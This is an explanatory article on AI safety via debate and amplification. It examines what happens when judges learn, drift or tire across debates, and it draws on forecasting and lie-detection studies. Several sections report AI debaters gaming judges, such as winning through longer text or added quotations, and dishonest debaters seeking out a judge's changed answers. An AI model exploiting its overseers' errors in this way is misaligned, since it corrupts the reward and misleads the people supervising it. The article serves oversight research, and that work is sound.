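# Judges who learn from one AI debate to the next: what oversight gains and what it risks

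## What does it mean for the judge of an AI debate to learn?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The only experiment they reported used an image classifier as the judge and single pixels as the arguments.

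In AI research, "debate" can also refer to methods in which several models discuss a problem and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these from judge-mediated debate, the kind discussed here, in which the arguments go to a judge who takes no side.

A person who has judged fifty debates has learned some technique, formed some hunches about how liars write, and picked up a good deal of incidental knowledge. They may also be tired. Any of these may affect their next verdict, but theoretical work usually treats the judge as unchanging from one debate to the next.

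### The game and its reward

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads everything and picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering for the other's mistakes.

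The hope rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater who says something false faces an opponent who knows just as much and is rewarded for finding the weak spot. The judge only has to recognise the weak spot when the opponent points it out. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting, though they support it with an analogy from complexity theory, in which debate lets a limited judge settle far harder problems than it could check directly.

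Winning matters because the verdict serves as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score, and shifts towards outputs that score higher. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve mathematics problems as a generator and to attack the solutions as a critic. An AI judge votes eight times on each exchange. The generator's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r, so if the generator wins six votes to two, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. After training, the debate is no longer required, and in the 2018 proposal the system can simply state its answer. A judge's error therefore does more harm than one wrong verdict, because the debaters will learn any regular pattern in the judge's errors.

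Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks with a single expert who argues for one answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs. Raters who cannot tell true outputs from plausible ones will train a model to sound truthful. Consultancy makes that danger explicit by randomly assigning the expert the wrong answer half the time.

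### One debate, from question to verdict

Michael and colleagues ran their debates at New York University with human debaters, most of them from the university's debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. One question, about a story called "The Cool War", was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to the Cubans. Debater A argued that he wanted scapegoats for a plan of his own, and debater B argued that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judge began by giving each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

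A opened with a passage in which two Cuban agents are under arrest, a cache of small arms has turned up, and the Cubans complain that a fat little Russian framed them. B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favoured "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge misread A's evidence as not mentioning arms, and moved to 70% for B for that reason. The judge also asked A to explain an ambulance in the passage, and asked B to quote the whole conversation with the Cubans.

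In the next round, A objected to the misreading and explained the ambulance. B quoted more of the sale but not the full passage. The judge conceded the mistake, moved to 60% for A, and again asked for the missing text. A then pointed out that the sale comes before the arrests, and quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice in a stolen car, having taken it from the Cubans. B finally supplied part of the missing passage, in which Pashkov pockets the invoice. The judge put 99% on A, who was right, and remarked that A's evidence came later in the story and that B had contested none of it.

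The extra rounds improved the judge's score. Judges in this study scored log₂(p), where p is the probability they assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each decision to continue. Ignoring that penalty, the judge would have scored log₂(0.3), or about −1.74, by stopping after the opening statements, which is worse than the −1 for a coin flip. The judge would have scored −0.74 by stopping a round later, and scored −0.01 with the final verdict.

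All of this movement, from 50 to 30 to 60 to 99, is updating within a debate, which is expected on every account of debate. Learning across debates starts afterwards. The judge saw the correct answer, filled in a form about why the verdict was right or wrong, and could now apply lessons from "The Cool War" to a debate about a different story. One possible lesson is to insist on the full passage, since B's own quotation ended up helping A. Another is that the exasperated debater is the honest one, since A asked whether the judge was serious. The debate supports both lessons equally well, but only the first has much to do with finding evidence.

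### A notation for judges with and without memory

Let x be the transcript of a debate: the question, the answers, the statements and quotations, and the judge's own questions where the judge may speak. Let v be the verdict, either a choice or a probability. A fixed judge is then a function of the transcript alone:

v = J(x)

Such a judge may change its mind many times while reading x and still count as fixed, because nothing from earlier debates affects its verdict. It also doesn't have to be deterministic. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines a debater's payoff as the probability that a given verifier accepts that debater's side, so a judge whose verdicts are random is still fixed if the odds for a given transcript stay the same.

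A learning judge needs a second argument, the judge state s, and a rule for changing it:

v = J(x, s)

s′ = U(s, x, v, f)

Here s is whatever the judge carries into the debate, s′ is what the judge carries out of it, and f is feedback, such as the correct answer or a score, which may be absent. Michael and colleagues gave feedback after every debate so that judges could correct their mistakes quickly, but warned that a deployed system may not have any. U still applies when f is missing, because the judge remembers the debate and the verdict and can form habits from them with no check on whether the verdict was right.

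When the verdict depends on the judge's state s, the order of debates matters, and the same judge can give one transcript two different verdicts in the same week. If the judge asks questions, s also affects the transcript x. For example, a judge who has learned to demand surrounding text will get transcripts that include more of it.

To keep the judge fixed, developers can hold s constant, as with an AI judge whose weights they never update, or an experimenter can reset it by bringing in a new person for each debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where each of 507 participants judged one debate to avoid "cross-debate contamination effects". The New York study was in between. Its judges saw many debates but never judged two questions about the same story, so they could carry over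 anything they learned except knowledge of the plot.

### What a judge can carry from one debate to the next

Checking skills are the most clearly useful kind of state. The New York group held regular feedback sessions to review debates that had gone wrong, and the resulting advice included asking for the text around a quotation and naming the exact lines for the expert to expand. Habits like these bring out evidence, so they should still help somewhat against a debater the judge has never met.

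The same sessions produced surface cues. One piece of advice for dealing with GPT-4, the AI debater in the study, was to look out for arguments with very few quotations, because these signalled dishonesty. This was probably sound advice in 2023, when GPT-4 was bad at arguing a false case, but it is unreliable as a general rule because any debater can add quotations. Some cues come from the set-up itself. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the researchers withheld each speech until both were finished. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, call such giveaways "tells" and worry that they may help honest people win debates in a way that would not carry over to AI debaters.

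Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often the judge is right. Judges in the New York debates who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time, and a judge who sees that figure can learn to report 88% confidence instead. This correction is useful because the judge's probability can be used directly in the debaters' reward. But it is specific to one population of debaters, and the same judge may be overconfident again against more skilful liars.

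The expectations a judge forms about debaters can help or mislead. The New York judges came to rule against almost anyone they caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to punish lies heavily. That norm rewards honesty as long as the judge can tell a lie from a mistake, and some honest debaters had merely misread the story. The judge of "The Cool War" gave weight to B's failure to contest A's evidence, which is good reasoning if B was skilled enough to find a reply when one existed. But if debaters often miss good replies, a judge who has come to treat every unanswered claim as proven will sometimes reward a false one.

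A judge's topic knowledge grows from one debate to the next, even if nobody intends it to. This should help the judge reach correct verdicts, but it spoils an experiment, because the judge may then reach a correct verdict without any help from the debate. A judge can also learn something false from a misleading debater and carry that belief into the next debate on the same topic. Carro and colleagues tested for useful carry-over by asking some judges, after a debate, about a different claim within the same topic. Accuracy rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

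Fatigue and drift bring few benefits. Michael and colleagues suspected that their judges often stopped too early because another round took effort that the scoring rule did not count, and a judge at the end of a long shift has more reason to stop. Drift is slower. For example, a judge gradually comes to give a 90% for the same amount of proof that once earned a 70%, without deciding to change the standard. Without feedback, the judge may never notice.

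### Three parties that may learn

The human judge is the obvious learner, but human time is expensive, and the 2018 proposal already included a plan to train models to predict human verdicts and let them judge most debates. Michael and colleagues sketch one way to do this, in which skilled people receive calibration training and continuous feedback, then judge a wide range of debates. An AI judge trains on the results, and fresh human judgments correct it as the debaters improve. The AI judge's state is mainly its weights, plus any earlier debates still in its context, the text it can see when it decides. If it trains to reproduce human verdicts, its weights can absorb whatever the people believed about quotations or exasperated debaters when they labelled the debates. Between rounds of training it is a frozen AI judge, and new debates don't change its weights.

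The debaters also learn, and their learning can be mistaken for the judge's. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen while the debaters trained against it. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's attacks grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. The debaters had found transcripts on which the unchanged function J gave wrong answers. This is judge hacking, which means winning through the judge's errors instead of through the better case. Limits of up to 150 words stopped it in that study, but they also restricted what the critic could explain. Falling accuracy during training therefore doesn't prove that a judge has got worse, and a judge whose accuracy holds steady may be improving just fast enough to keep up with the debaters.

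### Experience as a resource, experience as a weakness

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who will give up a bias once a debater exposes it can reach answers well beyond the judge's own ability, while a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will train debaters to confirm it. They suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, though they say this is only intuition. If they are right, and people are slightly below the threshold, a modest improvement in judging would determine whether training rewards truth or flattery. Judges could probably be taught to avoid many errors, too. In a third of the mistaken debates in New York, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, and people can learn to wait. The 2018 proposal lists teaching and practice among the possible remedies for biased judges. Debaters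 in training will also keep probing the judge for weaknesses as long as they are rewarded for it, and a fixed judge will have the same flaw in the ten-thousandth debate as in the first, whereas a judge who learns may notice a trick and stop falling for it.

Those who hold the opposing view accept the amplifier but question what experience puts into it. A judge learns from the debaters it has met so far, and training moves debaters towards whatever wins. Once a judge trusts quotations, a debater with a false answer can win by quoting more, and the judge will trust quotations more because they have a good record. Feedback should expose such cues, but it is reliable only for questions whose answers somebody already knows, and debate is meant to settle the others. On those other questions, much of the influence on s comes from the arguments themselves, which are made by parties with an interest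 in the next verdict.

Training does not remove every bias. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites evidence that even trained judges show anchoring, an undue pull from the first figure or impression, and hindsight bias, the feeling after the fact that the answer was obvious. Hindsight bias is a particular problem for learning, because a judge who misremembers how the case looked before the answer came out will draw the wrong lesson from it. The judge's errors may also be amplified in the trained system. In the formal model of *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), learning through debate is brittle to noise in the verifier's feedback, and a verifier that is not fully reliable can reduce accuracy disproportionately.

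## Which arguments for debate and amplification need a judge who does not change?

Like debate theory, the theory behind amplification assumes a fixed judge. Amplification is a related method in which a person answers hard questions with help from AI assistants. The theorists know that a fixed judge is a simplification. Irving and colleagues admit that the judges in their model are "limited but free of error", and a judge who makes no errors has little to learn. How much harm a changing judge does depends on where and how often a theory relies on the judge.

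### One judge for every possible ending

The 2018 proposal compares debate to a formal game. An algorithm H takes the place of the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, take turns making statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on about a question q. H then reads everything and outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice can force a win exactly when

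∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H sides with her. With no statements, H can settle only the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. With polynomially many statements, the game can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

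The formula contains a single judge, H. A real debate produces one transcript, but the best move at each turn depends on what H would output for all the transcripts that never happen, because Bob won't make a reply if he can see that it ends badly. In the image experiment, a search program actually ran the judge on many of these hypothetical endings. It tried 10,000 continuations before each move, or 60,000 in a game of six pixels. Irving and colleagues trained the judge in advance and deliberately kept it fixed, because training it alongside the debaters would have required the right answer during the game, which debate is supposed to work without.

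If the debaters have learned to predict the judge as it was at time t, but the judge at time t+1 decides, the argument fails at the step where the debaters choose their moves. Alice may open with an answer that would have won at time t but loses at t+1. The theorem still holds for any single debate whose judge is fixed before the opening statement and known to both debaters. Each such debate reaches the right answer by its own judge's standard, but two debates about the same question can reach opposite answers, even with perfect play, because their judges may differ.

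*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge who inspects only a few bits of the transcript. The judge's function completely determines the function that the debate computes, so a change in the judge can change what perfect debaters will answer, as well as how often the judge makes mistakes. In the paper's protocol for circuits, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation. The other, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a circuit with s logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, so 23 bits are enough for a circuit of about a million gates. To reduce the judge's reading in the same way for debates in general, Alice writes out the judge's own computation and Bob looks for a mistake in it. This only works if both debaters know exactly how the judge reasons, and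 if the judge still reasons that way.

But many changes in a judge do no harm. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰ (just over a million). If Bob disagrees, Alice splits the count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. After twenty rounds, they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime. The judge checks that Alice's figures add up and whether that number is prime. A judge who has become suspicious of long answers since the last debate will still reach the same verdict.

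Informal debates have less protection against changes in the judge. In another example from the 2018 proposal, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who learned about the expedited service in an earlier debate will decide on Bali one step sooner. But a judge who has learned to side with whoever first raises a practical objection will choose Alaska. The argument requires a judge whose decisions stay the same on the narrow points where debates end.

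### Human judgment as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* allows for an uncertain judge. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge can both do their parts with limited computation. The paper models human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any query. The answer may be random, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suggest thinking of each query as going to a randomly chosen person. But each query has a fixed probability of a yes, and every answer is drawn independently.

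One of their examples is a review of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Debater A carries out the review step by step, and many of the steps depend on judgment, such as whether a certain study has a clear methodological flaw. At each of these steps, A states the probability that a person would say yes, such as 75%. The two debaters then generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to settle the step. B can halt the process at any step by claiming that A's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to human raters, and A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to the probability A stated.

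How close it must be depends on K, which measures how strongly the final result reacts to small changes in the odds of the individual answers. With K = 1, the constants in the proof allow a gap of 1/600, less than a fifth of a percentage point, and require about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. Nobody would run the protocol with those numbers, but they illustrate the theorem's requirements. Suppose raters said yes 75% of the time while A was learning to predict them, and now say yes 76% of the time. A reports 75% in good faith, but the one-point gap is too large, so B halts the process and A loses.

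When the odds change, the argument fails at the step that compares an old prediction with a new sample. The samples may also not be independent if the same person answers twice and remembers the first answer. Ordinary disagreement between people is not a problem, because the model already includes it. A simpler version for deterministic judgments also still works fairly well when the judge changes, because A writes out the whole computation, B points to one step, and the verdict depends only on whether the judge still gives the same answer at that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some queries wrongly, as a judge who has drifted away from good answers would.

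### The same person at every node

Amplification starts from an idealised person. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), Paul Christiano describes a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and first wrote about it in 2016. In another version of the text, Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, he calls it the best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", though also "a pretty problematic model".

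In HCH, a person splits a question into sub-questions, copies of that person split those further, and each copy returns its answer to whoever asked. If the copies stop delegating at some depth, this structure is a tree. Every copy starts in the same state, so the order in which they answer doesn't matter.

A real person who worked through the nodes one at a time would not be carrying out HCH. By the last node they would have read all the earlier sub-questions, and they might answer the first one differently if they saw it again. The result would then depend on the order in which they worked through the nodes. The definition fails for such a person when it replaces the machine's answer with Hugh's, because this only makes sense if the Hugh who asks and the Hugh who answers are in the same state.

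A reader of the post, cousin_it, raised a related problem. HCH is a fixed point, a set of answers that reproduces itself when Hugh consults it, and there may be many fixed points, some of them weird. If Hugh changes, each of his states has its own fixed points, so answers that reproduce themselves when he consults them on Monday may not do so on Tuesday.

The division of labour still works if Hugh changes over time. People use reports from colleagues whose habits differ from their own, and Hugh can use an answer from an earlier Hugh in the same way. But he can't present the result as the considered judgment of one person.

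### The same person in every round

Iterated amplification trains an AI system towards something like HCH. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses Amplify^H(X) to denote a human expert H who answers questions with help from several copies of the current AI system X. At first X gives random answers, so H can only answer simple questions, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into simple pieces for X, and X learns from the resulting answers. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a huge team of copies of H.

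To save human time, a second model, H′, learns to imitate H's part in the process and generates most of the training data. Christiano and colleagues note that H′ needs continuous updating, because as X improves, H receives new kinds of sub-answers and H′ has to learn how H responds to them. H is supposed to stay the same. If H's standards also change, H′ learns from records that mix H's responses to new material with the effects of the changed standards.

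Drift does more damage in amplification than in debate because only H's decisions define the goal. There is no outside score, and what counts as a good answer is implicit in how H combines the sub-answers. If H gradually becomes less strict, so does the goal, and this does not show up as a mistake in training. The present H may also be building on answers that X learned from an earlier H. The system then approximates a team with an unplanned mix of different versions of H.

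The training procedure still works when H changes, because X has something to learn as long as H with X's help does better than X alone by H's current standard. The experiments show that X can keep up with a target that changes because X is improving, but they didn't test a changing H, since H was a hand-coded algorithm in all five toy tasks.

### What one per cent drift does to a tree

Consider an HCH tree with three sub-questions per node and four levels below the root. It has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes, and each needs one human call. Suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer, and that the person drifts slightly between two runs of the tree, so that each answer has a 1% chance of changing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one answer changes is

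1 − 0.99¹²¹ ≈ 0.70

Whether a change reaches the root depends on how people combine the answers. If each person takes the majority of three sub-answers that used to agree, the other two outvote a single changed sub-answer, and the root answer has only about a 1.03% chance of changing. If each person instead reports whether an odd number of the sub-answers were yes, every change reaches the root unless another change cancels it, and the root answer has a (1 − 0.98¹²¹)/2, or about 46%, chance of changing.

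A debate over the same tree needs the judge only once. Alice states her answer and the three sub-answers behind it. Bob disputes one of the sub-answers, or the way Alice combined them, and they continue down the tree until the judge decides a single point. With only one judgment, the chance of a changed decision is 1%.

That figure assumes Bob chose the point without knowing how the judge had drifted. If the judge's old answers were right, a dishonest Bob will look for a place where the judge now answers wrongly, and there is a 70% chance that the tree contains one. So debate saves the judge's time in any case, but it protects only against drift that the debaters can't find.

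Changes in a real judge's answers aren't independent either. A judge who has come to trust quotations will change their answer wherever somebody quotes. When changes cluster like this, more trees have no changed answers, but a tree that has any may have all three sub-answers wrong, in which case taking the majority can't correct the error.

### Four repairs

One repair is to include the history in the judge's input. If h is the full record of earlier debates and feedback, h and the judge's starting state determine the current state s, apart from chance. The judge's verdict is therefore a fixed function of the transcript x and the history h, or has fixed odds given both, and the 2018 theorem applies again provided h doesn't grow too long.

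However, the theorem now covers a different problem. It guarantees the right answer to a question given a history h, so the same question can still have different answers under different histories. The debaters have to know h to predict the judge, and since every debate adds to h, they never face exactly the same input twice. Debaters who plan across debates also have a reason to influence what goes into h.

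An AI judge can meet this condition literally, because developers can save its state and run it again from the same point. Ought, a research organisation that worked on amplification, includes a scheme of this kind in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each message to an agent returns a pointer to the agent's new state, and the old pointer still works, so a user can ask the earlier version something else. One problem Ought lists is that humans don't work this way.

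In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe meeting the same obstacle with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019. Their rules let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier moment in the debate, to catch any change in the opponent's account. They concede that this is impossible with people, and suggest substitutes such as a game between two teams of two. Human judges cannot be copied either, and giving one a file of old debates would not return that judge to an earlier state.

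Another option is to train the judge first and then hold it fixed, which preserves whatever it learned, including mistakes. In the 2018 image experiment, the judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9, because the judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Holding the judge fixed also fits poorly with iterated amplification, where a frozen H′ would soon face sub-answers unlike anything in its training. Christiano describes a variant of HCH in which a prediction algorithm stands in for Hugh. If that algorithm were frozen, the same snapshot of Hugh would answer all 121 nodes, but only as well as the algorithm predicts him.

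People can't stop forming memories when their training ends. Developers can get closer to an unchanging judge by freezing a model that imitates trained people. Irving and colleagues suggest checking such a model by showing it and a human the same debates. If the two disagree, though, either the model was wrong from the start or the human has changed since.

A more modest repair is to bound the drift, which means accepting that the judge changes and limiting how much it matters. The number K from doubly-efficient debate serves this purpose. Let M be a plan that relies on human judgment, O the judge before the change and O′ the judge after it. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other judge O′ and every input,

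|P[M^O = 1] − P[M^O′ = 1]| < K · max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

Here z ranges over all the queries a judge might receive. By the inequality, if no query's odds move by more than ε, the odds of the final result move by less than Kε. Under the model's assumptions, the plan initially gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time, so it will still be right more than half the time if Kε is at most 1/6. With K = 5, each query's odds can drift by up to 3.3 percentage points. A plan with a thousand steps can have a K of around 1,000, which lowers the limit to about 0.017 points. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras contrast the average of a population's answers, which barely moves when a few people change their minds, with whether an odd number of people said yes, which a single person can flip.

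This repair rules out delicate arguments, including correct ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) accepts a similar limitation for a different reason. In its protocol, one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then tries to show that one of those probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. An honest prover can count on winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the subclaims' probabilities. If all the available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. This stability condition deals with errors in the estimates, and the paper still models human judgment as a fixed oracle. But an argument that still works when the estimates are slightly wrong should usually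 still work when the judge is slightly different.

It is hard to check that a person stays within a bound. An experimenter could repeat old questions and count the changed answers. If none changed in 300 repeats, the experimenter could be about 95% confident that the rate of change was below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1/600, the gap allowed in the caffeine example, would take about 1,800 repeats with no changes. People also remember questions they have seen, which makes them look steadier than they are. The result would also be only an average over the questions asked, but the inequality requires a limit for every possible question, including those a dishonest debater would look for.

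The last fix treats the judge as a random draw from a population. Individuals may learn and change, provided that each query goes to a newly drawn person and the population's odds of giving each answer stay the same. Doubly-efficient debate already models human judgment this way. Carro and colleagues came close in practice by using each judge only once.

Using a new person for each judgment takes a lot of people, and it loses whatever a judge would have gained from practice, unless the recruiter trains everyone beforehand. It also leaves shared biases in place. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. If each judge is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. But on questions where each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. The change is more basic for HCH, because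 a tree with a different person at every node no longer describes any one person's enlightened judgment.

A population's judgments can also drift. Raters swap tips, and people who have read many AI-written arguments may judge them differently from people who have read none. A recruiter can check for this more easily than for drift in one person, because new people can answer old questions without remembering them. Of the four repairs, this is the only one that is easy for the individual judge, who only has to judge once and leave.

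## Why expect training to make better judges, and when does practice fail?

Using each judge only once may reduce accuracy a lot or hardly at all, because people become very good at some kinds of judgment with experience and barely improve at others.

### The case for superjudges

The hope that training judges will help rests on the threshold of judging ability that Irving and Askell proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Suppose the best honest debater beats the best liar in 48% of debates before a certain judge. A debater trained to win will then learn to lie. If a short course for the judge raised the figure to 52%, training the debater in the same way would produce an honest one, although the judge would hardly have changed.

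Irving and Askell have doubts about this model. The region between success and failure could be very wide, in which case a slightly better judge would produce only slightly better debates. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. In that case, no single pass mark would work for training, and its designers would have to find out which questions a given judge can handle. Irving and Askell suggest giving up on the rest and preventing AI systems from pretending to answer them.

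Irving and Askell's model for improving judges is the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's research programme on predicting world events. The project found amateur "superforecasters" who predicted better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Their skill came from particular methods and improved with careful practice and teamwork. Irving and Askell hope that researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They point out that the designers of a debate system can train the judges who need it and drop those who still judge badly, which psychologists can't do when they study people in everyday life.

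Judges' skill also has to transfer from debates that researchers can score to debates they can't score. Expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another. Irving and Askell think skill at evaluating arguments might carry over where knowledge doesn't, but they leave that question to experiments.

### What an hour of training did for forecasters

The Good Judgment Project was one of five teams in a forecasting tournament funded by the research arm of the US intelligence community, as its members recount in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report on four years of trials with a training module that took less than an hour. They compared trained forecasters with a control group by their Brier scores. In its simplest form, the Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

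(p − o)²

where p is the forecaster's probability of a yes, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The trained forecasters' scores were 6 to 11% better than the control group's.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the likelier outcome a 72% chance on every question would have an average score of 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. Improving that score by 6 to 11% is equivalent to giving the likelier outcome a 75 to 77% chance instead, while staying perfectly calibrated. The gain is modest, but the training was brief, and Irving and Askell cite evidence that such training still helped one to two years later. Practice seems to have added something the course didn't, since *Developing expert political judgment* describes the contributions of practice and cognitive ability as largely independent.

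According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), the training corrected cognitive biases and encouraged people to use reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases that show how often something usually happens.

Some forecasters were also consistently better than others. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years, and describes their skill as surprisingly consistent. Superforecasters can be selected because someone who does well one year will probably do well the next. *Forecasting Tournaments* attributes the project's success to several things besides training, including putting the best forecasters together in elite teams and combining forecasts with algorithms. Anyone who copied only the training should therefore expect something like the 6 to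 11% gain.

The participants were also above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Irving and Askell can't rule out that aligning an advanced AI system would take thousands or tens of thousands of people, and it would be harder to find that many similar volunteers.

Forecasting is a favorable case for training because elections and wars don't adapt to exploit forecasters' habits. A debate judge faces at least one party who is trying to mislead, so research on lie detection is a closer comparison in that respect.

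### What experience did for lie detectors

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50%. They tended to believe what they heard, so they correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

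Police officers, court judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors all meet liars at work. In 20 comparisons where such experts judged the same statements as other people, the experts did worse by 0.025 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.105 to 0.055). Even at the favourable end of that interval, the experts' advantage would be tiny. When Bond and DePaulo compared results across different studies, experts believed 52% of statements and non-experts 56%. Experts were also about one percentage point more accurate, but that advantage disappeared after statistical adjustment for differences between the studies. If experience changed these people at all, it made them more suspicious without making them better at detecting lies. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) combined 108 studies with 16,537 participants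 and also found no significant link between experience and accuracy. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarises a 2017 meta-analysis of children's lies, in which both professionals and laypeople were generally no better than chance.

Selecting the judges who are best at detecting lies is not promising either. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011) cites earlier work by Bond and DePaulo in which individuals barely differed in their ability to detect lies. Bond said in Science News' *Lie defectives* that "deception judgments depend more on the liar than the judge". Some people look honest, and others believe them whether or not they are lying. Bond and DePaulo think random variation is the most plausible explanation for the detection rates of around 70% that studies occasionally report.

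Experience with a particular speaker did help. People who had already seen the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't. This is mildly encouraging for a judge who meets the same AI debater many times. But people also tended to give familiar speakers the benefit of the doubt, which a dishonest debater could exploit.

Most of these people watched or listened to a single speaker for a short time, and nobody who knew the truth was there to point out the lie. The closest equivalent in debate research is therefore consultancy. In a debate, an opponent can bring up evidence that a liar would never volunteer, so the failure of experienced police officers to outperform students is better evidence about practice in consultancy than in debate.

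### What training did for lie detectors

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with an untrained group. On average, training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, which would take a typical person from 54% to about 57%. This rough conversion treats one standard deviation as about ten percentage points, because Bond and DePaulo's 54% is four points above chance and corresponds to about 0.4 standard deviations.

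Trained people got better at spotting lies, by 0.42 standard deviations, but not significantly better at recognising truths. Some of this gain may come from greater suspicion. Hauch and colleagues describe an experiment in which Masip and colleagues taught people worthless cues. People taught supposed signs of lying called more statements lies, and those taught supposed signs of honesty called more statements true. In consultancy, a judge who becomes more suspicious will catch more wrong answers but also reject more right ones. In a debate, the judge must choose one side, so being equally suspicious of both does not change the verdict.

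The effect depended on the type of training. Telling people only whether each judgment was right improved accuracy by 0.19 standard deviations across four studies, and the effect was close to zero without one unusually successful study. Training on body language and tone of voice improved accuracy by 0.28, and training on the content of what people said, such as whether a story was detailed and logically structured, improved it by 0.65 across seven studies. Hauch and colleagues suggest that feedback did so little because people learned that they were wrong but not which cue had misled them. Three studies combined feedback with instruction in nonverbal cues, and two of these also covered tone of voice. The effects in the three studies ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5, which is consistent with this explanation, but the studies are too few and their effects too varied to give a reliable average.

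These figures are probably somewhat too high. Published studies had an average effect of 0.37 and unpublished ones 0.20, which suggests that disappointing results were less likely to be published. Courses of 20 minutes or less had no measurable effect. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues later randomly assigned 90 people to learn to read fleeting facial expressions, to take a bogus course, or to have no training. Those who took the real course were no better at detecting lies than the others.

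*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* considers two explanations for poor lie detection. People may rely on the wrong cues, or there may be few valid cues to use. Training can correct the first problem, but practice can't teach people to recognise cues that don't exist.

### When experience produces skill

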